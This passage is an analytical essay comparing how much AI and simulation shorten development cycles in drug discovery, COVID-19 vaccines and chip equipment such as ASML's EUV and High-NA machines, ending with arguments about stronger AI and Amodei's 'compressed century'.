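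The table compares these dates with the estimates by Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly. The dates of the phase 2a trial come from Insilico Medicine.

| Step | Rentosertib | Months | Conventional estimate, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 | 54 |
| Candidate to phase 1 | February 2021 – February 2022 | 12 | 12 |
| Phase 1 and preparation for phase 2 | February 2022 – April 2023 | 14 | 18 |
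| Phase 2a and preparation for phase 3 | April 2023 – September 2026 | 41 | 30 |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 – December 2029 (planned) | 39 | 30 |
| Application and review | December 2029 – September 2030 (planned) | 9 | 18 |
| Whole path | | 133 | 162 |

The speed-up for the whole path is

$$S = \frac{162}{133} = 1.2$$

Insilico saved three years before nomination and, if it keeps to its plan, will lose about seven months of that afterwards. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI usually speeds up the work before nomination, but "after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic".

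The speed-up depends somewhat on the conventional timeline used for comparison. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review, says that conventional projects often take three to six years to get from a target to phase 1. Adding IQVIA's ten years for trials and regulatory review gives a total of 13 to 16 years, and a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times. Even if Insilico had found its candidate on the first day, the full path would have taken 115 months, only 1.4 times as fast as the conventional estimate. At average success rates, a drug entering phase 3 has about a 55% chance of approval, so Insilico's drug may never be approved, which would leave no complete timeline to measure.

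### The COVID-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest counterexample to the pattern of slow clinical trials. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their first human trial in April and their main trial in late July, and had results in November. Britain authorised their vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December, 11 months after the sequence was published.

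New vaccines often take ten years or more to develop, so the speed-up was about 11-fold. Compared with the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years and is often called the previous record holder, the speed-up was a little over 4-fold. These figures use the time to emergency authorisation. The Pfizer vaccine received full US approval in August 2021, after 19 months.

Companies overlapped steps they normally take in sequence. Pfizer put all three phases into a single trial plan, so it could move from one to the next without a long gap. Manufacturers built production lines and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application, and the FDA reached its decision three weeks after Pfizer applied.

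Overlapping steps is expensive because some of the work is wasted. The US government committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. This moved much of the financial risk from companies to taxpayers. Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021. By then researchers around the world were working on more than 200 vaccines, so 11 months is the development time of only the fastest successful ones.

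The trials were also quick because infections were common. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease to allow a comparison, and the time this takes is roughly

$$t = \frac{E}{N \times \lambda}$$

where *E* is the number of cases needed, *N* the number of participants and λ the average rate at which they fall ill. Pfizer's main analysis counted 170 cases among about 43,000 participants: 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as long to collect as many cases. Developers of Zika vaccines had that problem when the epidemic faded in 2017, leaving too few infections to show whether their vaccines worked.

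Recruiting was exceptionally fast too, because almost any healthy adult could take part and many wanted to. Pfizer's roughly 150 sites each enrolled about 80 people a month, about 300 times the rate in Insilico's plan. A trial for a rare lung disease could not recruit that fast, however much money was spent on it.

Some of the work had also begun long before January 2020. Scientists had spent years developing messenger RNA vaccines, and had learned from research on related coronaviruses how to keep the spike protein in the right shape. Measuring development time from the viral sequence leaves out this earlier work. But the earlier work doesn't explain why the trials were so fast, since many ordinary drugs also enter phase 1 after years of research.

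Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in 2020, so even instant design by AI would have brought the vaccine forward by only about two days.

### Waits set by biology and by institutions

Some of the waiting in 2020 was unavoidable. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart, their immune systems needed time to respond, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose because most serious side effects of vaccines appear by then. The rest of the waiting depended on money, rules and habits. Rentosertib's planned 103 months from phase 1 to approval can be divided the same way.

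| Wait | Months | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 and preparation for phase 2 | 14 | Both |
| Recruiting patients for phases 2a and 3 | 39 | Both: how rare the disease is, and how many hospitals take part |
| Treating and following the last patients | 15 | Biology |
| Gap between phase 2a and phase 3 | 25 | Institutions |
| Analysis, application and review | 10 | Institutions |

Waiting for the drug to act in the last patients takes only 15% of the time. If Insilico doubled the number of sites without slowing recruitment at each, it would save about 20 months. Cutting the 25-month gap to three months would save another 22. Together they would bring approval forward by three and a half years, which is more than AI saved in finding the drug. The speed-up of the whole path would rise from 1.2 times to about 1.8 times. In practice, the savings would be smaller, because new sites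 would compete for some of the same patients and Insilico needed part of the gap to analyse its results and plan a larger trial.

Even the waits in the biology row depend partly on how much evidence regulators require. Regulators accept a year of lung measurements as evidence that a fibrosis drug works. If they insisted on counting deaths, the trial would take longer. Chipmakers make a similar choice when they decide how long to test a new machine before relying on it.

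Companies and regulators already have ways to shorten the institutional waits. Aitken reports that drugs on the FDA's faster routes typically reach the market one to two years sooner, although those routes are meant for serious diseases, where trials may be quicker anyway. Trials with newer designs, such as those that adapt as results come in, rose from 7.5% of trial starts in 2010 to 17% in 2022. The IQVIA Institute found that each of these trials takes longer but the programmes that use them are shorter, as one would expect if each replaces several separate trials.

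AI might also help here. Companies are using it to find eligible patients, set up trials and handle data, and Applied Clinical Trials describes early attempts to use it to shorten the gaps between trials. It could save considerable time there, because much of each gap goes on analysis, planning and paperwork, which AI can already do faster than people. IQVIA is optimistic, but it sells such services and has not yet reported any time saved across whole programmes, so its optimism needs checking against results. AI would not shorten the treatment period itself, which was a year for rentosertib.

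## AI and simulation in chip equipment development

Drug companies have timed some of their AI projects from the start to a dated milestone, but chip equipment makers have published hardly any such timings. Most of the speed-ups equipment makers report are for a single simulation or for work on an existing machine. The only promised speed-up for a whole development cycle depends mainly on having engineers from several companies work in the same building.

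Toolmakers' announcements often mix three kinds of work. Developing a machine means designing it, building it and making it reliable. Tuning a recipe means finding the settings, such as gas pressure and temperature, at which a finished machine makes the film or pattern a chipmaker wants. Running a machine means keeping it productive in a factory. A forecast of when the next machine will arrive is mainly about development, but recipe tuning matters too, because a chipmaker can't use a new machine in production without recipes for it.

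### How long lithography machines have taken

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s. His audience at a 1986 conference was highly sceptical, according to Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022), a history published by ASML. ASML started its programme in 1997, and the first phones containing chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's talk and 22 years after ASML's programme began. Accordingly, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 30-year race, while ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* describes a 20-year journey.

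ASML has since developed a successor called High-NA. It has a higher numerical aperture, which means that its optics focus light from a wider range of angles and so print finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives its resolution as 8 nanometres, compared with 13 for the earlier EUV machines.

| Milestone | First EUV machines | High-NA machines |
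|---|---|---|
| ASML commits to the programme | 1997 | November 2016 |
| Prototypes reach research centres | 2006 | – |
| First machine ships to a chipmaker | 2010 | December 2023 |
| First production model ships | 2013 | 2025 |
| Chipmakers use it in volume | 2019 | 2025–2026 (ASML's expectation) |
| Commitment to volume use | 22 years | About 9–10 years (expected) |

In November 2016 ASML agreed to buy a quarter of the chip-optics business of the German company Zeiss, partly to develop the new lenses. Engineers had studied such lenses before then, so the last figure in the table is a minimum. The expected date of volume use comes from ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. In 2022 the company planned to ship the first High-NA machine by the end of 2023 and expected volume use in 2025. It shipped the machine on schedule.

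The first EUV machines took so long to develop partly because their light source was too weak. A laser has to hit 50,000 tin droplets a second, each twice, to create a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, and for years the source fell far short. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, told Hofman that customers would hold up the company's old forecasts at conferences and point out how little it had achieved. He had once predicted volume production in 2006. Better simulation might have saved some of those years, but nobody had run such a plasma at that power before, so the engineers presumably had little data to check a model against.

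Customers also took a long time to put the machine to use. Nine years passed between the first delivery to Samsung and the first phones with chips made on it, and Benschop says chipmakers needed one or two generations of chip technology to learn how to use it. They had to adapt the masks that carry the circuit pattern, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and the chip design software, and a change to any of these affected the others.

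Chipmakers also want proof that a machine is reliable. *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits* explains that a breakdown can stop a production line in a factory that cost billions of dollars. Installation is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel says the production model of the High-NA machine arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

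High-NA took about seven years from commitment to first delivery, compared with 13 for the original machines, so that part of the cycle was 1.8 times as fast. The most likely reason is that ASML reused so much. The new machine needed different optics, and Zeiss had to invent ways to make and measure them, but it kept the wavelength, the tin plasma and the vacuum. Kendall's view that engineers can trust their models more when they modify a proven system seems to apply here too.

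Nanoimprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the wafer like a stamp, took similarly long to reach the market. Molecular Imprints, an American company, began developing it in 2001. Canon later combined Molecular Imprints' imprinting module with its own experience of building lithography machines, and began selling the resulting machine in October 2023, 22 years after Molecular Imprints started.

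Makers of etching and deposition tools publish fewer dates. Applied Materials (2026), an American maker of both, says a technology typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to high-volume manufacturing.

### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports the industry's most careful published experiment on AI. It tested, on a simulated machine, whether algorithms could tune a recipe more cheaply than experienced engineers. The researchers all worked for Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition tools.

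The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole through a film of silicon dioxide. An etching tool turns gases into a plasma, whose ions and reactive molecules eat away the parts of the wafer that a mask leaves exposed. Each player chose 11 settings, including pressure, electrical power and gas flows, and received a picture of the resulting hole with six measurements, such as its width at the top and how much of the mask remained. A player won when all six were within the target range.

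On real equipment, an experiment like this costs more than $1,000. The game therefore charged $1,000 for every recipe and another $1,000 for every batch of recipes submitted together. With *R* recipes in *B* batches, the cost was

$$C = \$1{,}000 \times (R + B)$$

Kanarik and colleagues tried 35,000 random recipes and put the chance of success at 0.003% each, so only about one of them worked.

Three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three junior ones with less than a year played the game. They usually tried about four recipes per batch and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time so they could explain the result. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The junior engineers spent about twice as much as the senior ones to make the same progress. All six improved quickly at first and then slowed, because a change that corrected one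 measurement tended to worsen another.

Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation, the method that most self-driving laboratories use, on the same game 100 times each. The algorithms had no prior information about plasmas, and each run started with 32 random recipes, which cost at least $33,000 at the game's prices. The researchers stopped each run once it had cost as much as the best engineer's. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target within that limit. One run was allowed to continue for comparison, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

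The algorithms did much better when they took over from the engineer partway through, using the engineer's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. Kanarik and colleagues tested five handover points.

| Algorithm | Runs cheaper than the engineer, algorithm alone | Runs cheaper than the engineer, earliest handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 11% | 42% |

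At the earliest handover, combining the engineer with an algorithm usually cost more than the engineer alone. The cost fell as the engineer supplied more data, up to the third handover point, and then rose. At that third point, the median cost with the third algorithm was $52,000, about half what the engineer spent alone.

The engineer did better at the start because they knew which parts of an enormous range were worth trying. That knowledge mattered more than the search method. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guesses within the engineer's narrower range would have beaten the engineer's cost 13% of the time, more often than any of the algorithms did on the full range. Close to the target, however, the six measurements depended on many settings at once. The algorithms could change all the settings together, while the engineer kept paying for experiments from which they learned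 little. The 50 chemists who competed against an algorithm also led early and fell behind later.

But halving the cost may not have saved much time, because the algorithms tried only one recipe per batch. If the best engineer used batches of four, $105,000 paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches. Suppose that the engineer handed over to an algorithm after spending $20,000 on 16 recipes in four batches. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 more recipes in 16 batches. The combination would then need 52 fewer recipes than the engineer alone but only one fewer batch, which would save one day if every batch took a day. Handing over after $30,000 would reduce the total to 17 batches. An algorithm that chose several recipes at a time could save more days.

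The simulated task also leaves out much of what makes real recipes difficult. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulation because real wafers, measuring instruments and etching tools vary so much that the contest would have been hard to interpret, but production engineers have to deal with that variation. The simulator reproduced the trends in real data only qualitatively, and it was "not precisely predictive", according to the abstract of a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*. It modelled a single hole, while a chipmaker needs billions of good holes across each wafer and has to get the same result months later on another copy of the machine. The etching tool never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how fast engineers can develop a new one.

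The result is also old. The algorithms tested in 2023 were given no knowledge of chemistry, and Kanarik and colleagues expected that adding it would let engineers hand the work over to the algorithms earlier. Today's language models were trained on most of the published literature on plasmas, so they could probably do some of the engineer's early work. They would have less information about a particular company's machines, because toolmakers keep much of that data private.

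According to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023), Lam said it was already applying the lessons to its own development work. Lam Research later said in slides that the study had "reduced chip development costs by 50%", but the study measured the cost of only one simulated step, and a chip needs hundreds of real steps.

### What toolmakers have claimed since

On 12 October 2026, Applied Materials opened a research centre called EPIC in Silicon Valley, with a planned investment of $5 billion. The company expects the centre to cut the time from concept to commercial use for each new generation of chip technology from 10–12 years to as little as six, according to *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future* (Oreskovic, 2026). At six years, the whole cycle would be 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

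Applied expects most of this gain to come from how people work together. Kwon (2026), in *어플라이드, 美 반도체 R&D센터 공개…삼성·SK 참여*, reports that materials research, machine development, process integration and trial production used to take place at separate sites. At EPIC, researchers from Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix will work beside Applied's engineers and use its newest machines early. Competing chipmakers will have private laboratories. In terms of the build-test formula, this arrangement should shorten each loop and let chipmakers start their own work before Applied has finished.

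That is a sensible way to shorten the long wait after a machine's first delivery, but early access doesn't guarantee speed. ASML put EUV prototypes in two research centres in 2006, and chipmakers still needed 13 more years. No one can check Applied's figure soon, because a technology that starts at EPIC in 2026 and takes six years will arrive in 2032. The old duration is also uncertain. If it were 15 years, the top of the range that Applied gave in March 2026, taking six years instead would be a 2.5-fold speed-up. The centre also opened months late. In 2023 the company had planned to open it in early 2026, according to IoT World Today's *Applied Materials Invests $4B in Chip R&D Center*.

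The largest speed-ups are for simulations. Applied Materials uses density functional theory, the same method that DeepMind used to check its crystals, to predict how new materials will behave in a chip. Applied says that with Nvidia's software, a typical simulation that took five days on 64 ordinary processor cores now takes two hours on one graphics processor, which it describes as about 55 times as fast. The figure depends on the comparison, though. Digital Engineering 24/7 reported that early results on similar work showed a potential 30-fold speed-up over open-source software on ordinary processors, and that an earlier project had achieved an eightfold speed-up.

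How much calendar time this saves depends on whether engineers have to run the simulations in sequence. If each of 50 simulations builds on the last, they save about eight months. If they can run all 50 at once on separate computers, they save five days. In practice, they will probably run far more simulations than before, which should lead to better materials and perhaps fewer failed experiments. They will still have to make the film and test it.

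Applied Materials' ACE+ software comes closer to machine design. It simulates gas flow, heat and plasma inside a process chamber, so engineers can test a chamber design before building it. Applied says graphics processors make some ACE+ simulations up to 35 times as fast, turning a week-long study into a same-day one. That figure is for "topography" simulations, which presumably calculate how the wafer's surface changes shape. If so, the speedup is more relevant to tuning recipes than to designing chambers. Nvidia's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* adds that engineers can convert the results into an approximate model that immediately shows the effect of changing a setting. Nvidia sells the processors, and neither company says how many prototype chambers the software has replaced.

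Lam makes a similar range of claims. Lam Research (2024) describes virtual builds, in which engineers try out a machine's design in software before making any parts, and simulated training for the people who install machines. It says that these save time and money but does not say how much. Lam's engineers also built a digital model of the process for making an advanced type of transistor, and used machine learning to correct several causes of failure at once. In the simulation, the share of working devices rose from 1.6% to 87.2%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins*. This shows that the method can find a good recipe in the model. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* makes the more modest claim that a model calibrated against real memory chips lets engineers find faults with fewer test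 wafers.

ASML has said less about its own development work. In September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, partly to use its models in research and development. The announcement mentioned faster time to market but gave no figure.

Nvidia's best-known claim in lithography is that its cuLitho software speeds up the calculations needed to design masks. Light bends as it passes through a mask, so engineers must distort the mask's pattern to print the right shape on the wafer, and calculating the distortion takes a great deal of computing. In March 2023, Nvidia said that cuLitho, which it developed with ASML and TSMC, could cut the work for one mask from two weeks to an eight-hour shift, a speed-up of 42 times. The calculation prepares a chip design for a machine that already exists. Faster calculation could also shorten the introduction of a new machine, because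 chipmakers have to redesign and reprint test masks as they learn how the machine behaves, but they would still have to make each mask and print wafers with it.

| Claim | Reported change | Compared with | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied's EPIC centre | 10–12 years to as little as six (promised) | Typical past programmes | Developing machines and recipes together |
| Applied's materials simulation | Five days to two hours | 64 processor cores | Choosing materials |
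| Applied's chamber and process simulation | Up to 35 times as fast | Week-long studies | Mostly tuning recipes, partly developing machines |
| Lam's virtual builds | No figure | Physical prototypes | Developing machines |
| Lam's transistor model | 1.6% to 87.2% working devices | Starting recipe in the same model | Tuning recipes |
| Nvidia's mask computation | Two weeks to eight hours | Ordinary processors | Preparing chip designs |
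| Applied's factory models | No figure | Changes made without a model | Running machines |

Of the two claims that are most clearly about developing machines, the one about EPIC is a promise and the one about virtual builds is a description without numbers. AI may still have shortened machine development, but toolmakers have good reasons to keep their schedules secret, and machines that engineers began designing with the AI of 2025 or 2026 are not finished yet. For now, the speed-ups of 35 and 55 times, like Danfoss's hundredfold gain in testing designs, are very weak evidence of when the next machine will be ready.

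### New lithography companies

Several start-ups say they can develop lithography machines much faster than ASML did. They rely mainly on different physics and fresh designs, so their results will be evidence about AI only if they explain how they used it.

Some of their claims about speed are hard to interpret. A Russian start-up says that its machine could expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. The two weeks presumably refer to a machine that draws patterns with a single beam. An EUV machine printing 125 wafers an hour takes about 29 seconds for each, so the Russian machine would take about ten times as long. The company had built and tested one component by August 2026 and promised a full prototype within three years.

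Substrate, an American company founded in 2022, plans to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator. When it revealed its plans in October 2025, it showed images of printed patterns with features about 12 nanometres wide and said it aimed to mass-produce chips in 2028. *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026) describes another company with a similar approach.

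Printing fine patterns is an early milestone. Researchers in Albany, New York, used one of ASML's prototypes to make the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008, and chipmakers first sold products made with EUV in 2019. Even if Substrate's images were equivalent to those test chips, which is a generous assumption, the company would have to do in about three years what took ASML and its customers 11. It would have to move almost four times as fast through a stage that consists largely of making the machine fast and reliable. Substrate can learn from ASML's mistakes, and it plans to run its own factory, so it won't have to persuade an outside chipmaker to adopt the machine. But X-ray lithography needs its own masks and coatings.

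xLight, another American start-up, has set itself a narrower task. It wants to replace the tin plasma with a free-electron laser, which makes light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets, and to supply that light to scanners like ASML's. In June 2026 it was raising $350 million, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. Its chairman is Pat Gelsinger, who used to run Intel. The company said in late 2025 that it hoped to print its first wafers by 2028, though it had yet to build its prototype.

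xLight can reuse the rest of the machine, so its plan resembles High-NA more than the original EUV programme, and a short schedule is more believable than it is for Substrate. Physicists have also run free-electron lasers for decades, but as research instruments, which can stop for repairs. If one large laser supplied several scanners, as xLight proposes, a fault could stop them all at once. Chipmakers would therefore probably want a long record of reliable operation before connecting a factory to one.

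## Which industry's record best predicts chip equipment development

No industry's record fits chip equipment at every stage. Like aircraft, lithography machines have expensive prototypes and long supply chains, but a chipmaker can test one without risking a pilot's life and needs no regulator's approval to use it. Aerospace is the best single comparison for a whole machine, while automated laboratories are a better comparison for tuning recipes. The choice makes only a modest difference, since the records of all four industries give speed-ups between about 1.25 and 1.45 in a hypothetical eight-year programme. A much larger speed-up would require faster building, testing and approval, and writers on AI disagree about whether stronger AI would make that possible.

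### Six features that affect how much time a programme can save

| Feature | Chip equipment | Aerospace with linked models | SpaceX | Automated laboratories | AI drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well models predict the physics | Partly: optics are well understood, plasmas and contamination less so | Mostly: smooth airflow is easy to simulate, turbulence at steep angles is not | Partly: some faults appear only when a whole rocket flies | Poorly for new compounds: 3 of 34 predictions succeeded in one strict test | Mixed: binding is fairly predictable, the effect on a patient is not |
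| Cost of a prototype | Very high: an EUV machine costs up to about $400 million | High: the T-7A programme began with only five test jets | Low for early steel shells, high for a Starship with 39 engines | Very low: a sample can be a few grams of powder | Low: Insilico makes about 70 molecules per project |
| Length of a test | Seconds to print a wafer, but months or more to show reliability | Years: flights take hours, but the T-7A needs about five years of them | Weeks to months between flights | Minutes to days, unless the sample has to age | Years: finding patients often takes longer than treating them |
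| Whether a failure is tolerable | Yes at the maker's site, hardly in a factory, where it can stop a production line | No: a pilot is on board | Yes, if there is no crew or customer's cargo | Yes: a failed sample costs little and adds data | Yes in the laboratory, no in people |
| Who must approve the product | A few chipmakers, which profit if it arrives early | One government customer with its own testers | Launch regulators, then NASA or satellite owners | Nobody for an experiment, customers for a product | A regulator, which earns nothing from an early sale |
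| How far it builds on a proven product | Often far: High-NA kept the wavelength and the tin plasma | Varies: the F-15EX reused an airframe, the T-7A did not | Varies: the Falcon 9 reused an engine, Starship developed new ones | Often far: most A-Lab successes used recipes modelled on published ones | Often far: companies favour well-studied targets |

These features matter at different stages, so simply counting the matches would be a mistake. Good models and cheap prototypes matter most while engineers are still changing the design, but the length of qualification depends mostly on what evidence the approver wants.

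Aircraft development most resembles lithography machine development after the first prototype, when the T-7A lost most of its time. Its engineers had to wait for suppliers, share a handful of test jets and correct behaviour that their models had not predicted. ASML could face all three problems. According to TechSpot, it relies on Zeiss for optics, Trumpf for lasers and VDL for mechatronic systems. It also can't afford many spare machines. In other ways the T-7A is too pessimistic a comparison, because chip machines don't need ejection seats and ASML has not tied itself to an underpriced contract with a single buyer.

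SpaceX's record shows what short development cycles can do, but ASML would find them hard to copy. SpaceX makes most of its own parts, whereas a change to ASML's optics involves another company. ASML moved some way towards SpaceX's approach in 2013, when it bought the laser maker Cymer to secure a critical part of the EUV machine. It can also test a light source or a wafer stage repeatedly without building a whole machine. These tests would find faults in the part but might miss those that appear only when the parts work together.

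Drug companies have the best data on how long projects take, and their pattern of fast design followed by slow testing may well recur in chip equipment. But the reasons for slow testing differ, because drug trials depend on how fast a patient's disease progresses, while a chipmaker can run a machine day and night and learn something from every wafer. The chipmaker also bears the cost of its own delays, so it has more reason than a drug regulator to reconsider a test that takes too long.

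Chip equipment is itself varied. An etching experiment costs a little over $1,000, so tuning recipes on an existing etching tool is more like materials research than jet development. China's experience also suggests that lithography is unusually hard. Chinese companies already sell etching and deposition tools in large numbers, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts their lithography output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. China's EUV prototype has not made any chips. A forecast based on etching tools could therefore be much too optimistic for lithography.

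### Upgrades and new kinds of machine

An upgrade has two advantages over a new kind of machine. Engineers can check their models against years of data from the existing version, and customers already have the masks, coatings and working practices it needs. The best comparisons for an upgrade are therefore projects that reused something proven, such as the F-15EX, the Falcon 9 with its existing engine, and High-NA.

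A new kind of machine is more like Starship, a hypersonic missile or a drug for an untested target. Its makers don't know how many faults remain or whether their models cover the conditions that matter. AI could save more years on such a machine because the project is longer, but it may save a smaller share of the total time.

ASML's dates show why. Nine of the first EUV programme's 22 years came after the first machine reached a chipmaker. If all the earlier work had taken no time, the speed-up would have been

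$$\frac{22}{9} = 2.4$$

For High-NA, the time after the first delivery should be two or three years out of nine or ten, which caps the speed-up at 3.3 to 4.5 times. These ceilings are a little too low, because ASML was still strengthening the first machines' light source after delivering them, and better engineering tools could have shortened that work too.

Some machines also fall between an upgrade and a new design. TechSpot reports that ASML is targeting 2033 for a High-NA machine that uses larger masks and should be 40% more productive. Most of the machine will be familiar, but mask makers will have to change what they produce. As of late 2026, the target is about seven years away, even though the machine is mostly an upgrade and ASML already has access to today's AI.

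### An invented eight-year programme

To see how much the choice of industry matters, suppose that a toolmaker needs two years for research and 1.5 years each for design, prototype, integration and qualification. These durations are invented and do not describe any real machine. If *s* is the speed-up of each stage, the new total is

$$T = \frac{2}{s_{\text{research}}} + \frac{1.5}{s_{\text{design}}} + \frac{1.5}{s_{\text{prototype}}} + \frac{1.5}{s_{\text{integration}}} + \frac{1.5}{s_{\text{qualification}}}$$

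The table applies one record at a time and leaves the other stages unchanged.

| Record | Effect on the programme | New total, years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital engineering in general | Every stage takes 20% less time, Kendall's "best feel" | 6.4 | 1.25 |
| T-7A | Research, design and prototype are twice as fast | 5.5 | 1.45 |
| Falcon 9 | Everything before qualification is 1.6 times as fast | 5.6 | 1.44 |
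| Automated laboratories | Research is six times as fast | 6.3 | 1.26 |
| AI drug discovery | Research and design are three times as fast | 5.7 | 1.41 |

In the drug pattern, research and design shrink from 3.5 years to 1.2, and the other 4.5 years don't change. The sixfold improvement in the laboratories saves less time than the threefold improvement in drugs because it applies only to research.

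Most of these entries are generous. The T-7A's factor of two depends on an assumed baseline. The laboratories' factor of six counts only experiments, and a toolmaker's research involves much more than searching for the best settings. The factor of three for drugs comes from a single drug, rentosertib. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 seems defensible for drug companies generally, and it would make the eight-year programme only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

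The T-7A row also assumes that an early prototype doesn't lengthen later stages. Integration and qualification would take longer if the rush left more faults for test engineers to find. If those two stages together grew from three years to 5.5, the programme would again take eight years, cancelling the time saved at the start.

Each stage that stays fixed lowers the largest possible speed-up. With only qualification fixed, the limit is

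$$\frac{8}{1.5} = 5.3$$

If integration is also fixed, the limit falls to 2.7. If prototype, integration and qualification are all fixed, the limit is 1.8, however good the AI becomes at research and design.

The next table starts from the drug pattern and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | New total, years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Research and design are only 1.5 times as fast | 6.8 | 1.2 |
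| Research and design take no time at all | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Research and design originally took five of the eight years | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| The other three stages become 1.5 times as fast | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| The other three stages become three times as fast | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The most important assumption is that prototype, integration and qualification don't get faster. Speeding up those stages 1.5-fold would save more time than increasing the speed-up of research and design from threefold to infinite. How the eight years are divided between stages also matters, and toolmakers could settle this by publishing each stage's start and end dates.

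### Whether stronger AI and higher demand would change the pattern

People who expect AI to transform industry can object to every row of these tables. Their argument depends on four premises: the AI in past projects was weak, stronger AI would help with more of the work, demand was too ordinary for anyone to pay much for speed, and very high demand would shorten the remaining waits. If all four hold, the time savings in past projects are closer to a minimum for future projects than to a forecast.

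The AI available to these projects was weak. SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 without modern AI, Insilico designed rentosertib with software from around 2020, and the algorithms in Lam's experiment began with no knowledge of plasmas. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) points out that AI systems have since begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The earlier speed-ups in research and design are therefore probably too low as estimates for a project that starts now.

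Stronger AI would also help with more of the work. It should speed up the kind of desk work that delayed the T-7A and lengthened the gaps between drug trials, but it will have less effect on how long a subcontractor takes to deliver a part. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues more generally that AI's hardest problems limit what it can transform, which is an informal version of Amdahl's law.

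The claim about ordinary demand is only partly true. Demand for a COVID-19 vaccine was about as high as demand can get, but demand for chipmaking machines is also unusually high. ASML has reported a record $13 billion quarter, and its customers are eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). So far the company has promised to build more machines, and its 2033 target shows no sign of a shorter development cycle. China has had a strong national motive to develop EUV for years and has not produced chips with it. But export controls also cut it off from important suppliers, so its slow progress does not show that demand makes no difference.

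Demand could still rise much further. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines AI chips that cost $2 an hour to run and earn $20 or even $200 by doing a knowledge worker's job. A million chips earning $20 an hour would bring in $480 million a day, more than the price of an EUV machine. If a better machine would put a million more such chips to work, saving one day would be worth wrecking a prototype. Toolmakers could order several versions of each difficult part, pay suppliers to keep capacity idle and overlap their loops as SpaceX did with steel shells. Money would remove one of the main differences between lithography machines and early Starships, but toolmakers would still have to wait for the first copy of each new part to be made.

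The effect of demand on qualification is less obvious. Suppose that skipping some tests lets a chipmaker use a machine *m* months earlier but adds a probability *p* of a fault that costs *d* months of output. If a month's output is worth *v*, the chipmaker should skip the tests when

$$m v > p d v \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > p d$$

The value of chips doesn't affect whether a chipmaker should skip tests, because it scales the gain from starting early and the loss from a breakdown equally. If skipping six months of tests adds a 20% chance of a fault that damages wafers all along the line and loses 40 months of output, the expected loss is eight months. That exceeds the six months gained, so the chipmaker should keep testing at any chip price. Vaccine makers ran full phase 3 trials in 2020 despite the high value of an early vaccine.

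High demand should therefore shorten delays that extra spending can reduce. It gives chipmakers much less reason to accept a machine on less evidence, unless they can try it on a separate line where a fault would do little damage.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known case for very fast progress after powerful AI arrives in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that these copies would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

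He starts with a small number of discoveries, mostly new ways to measure or alter living things, that come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

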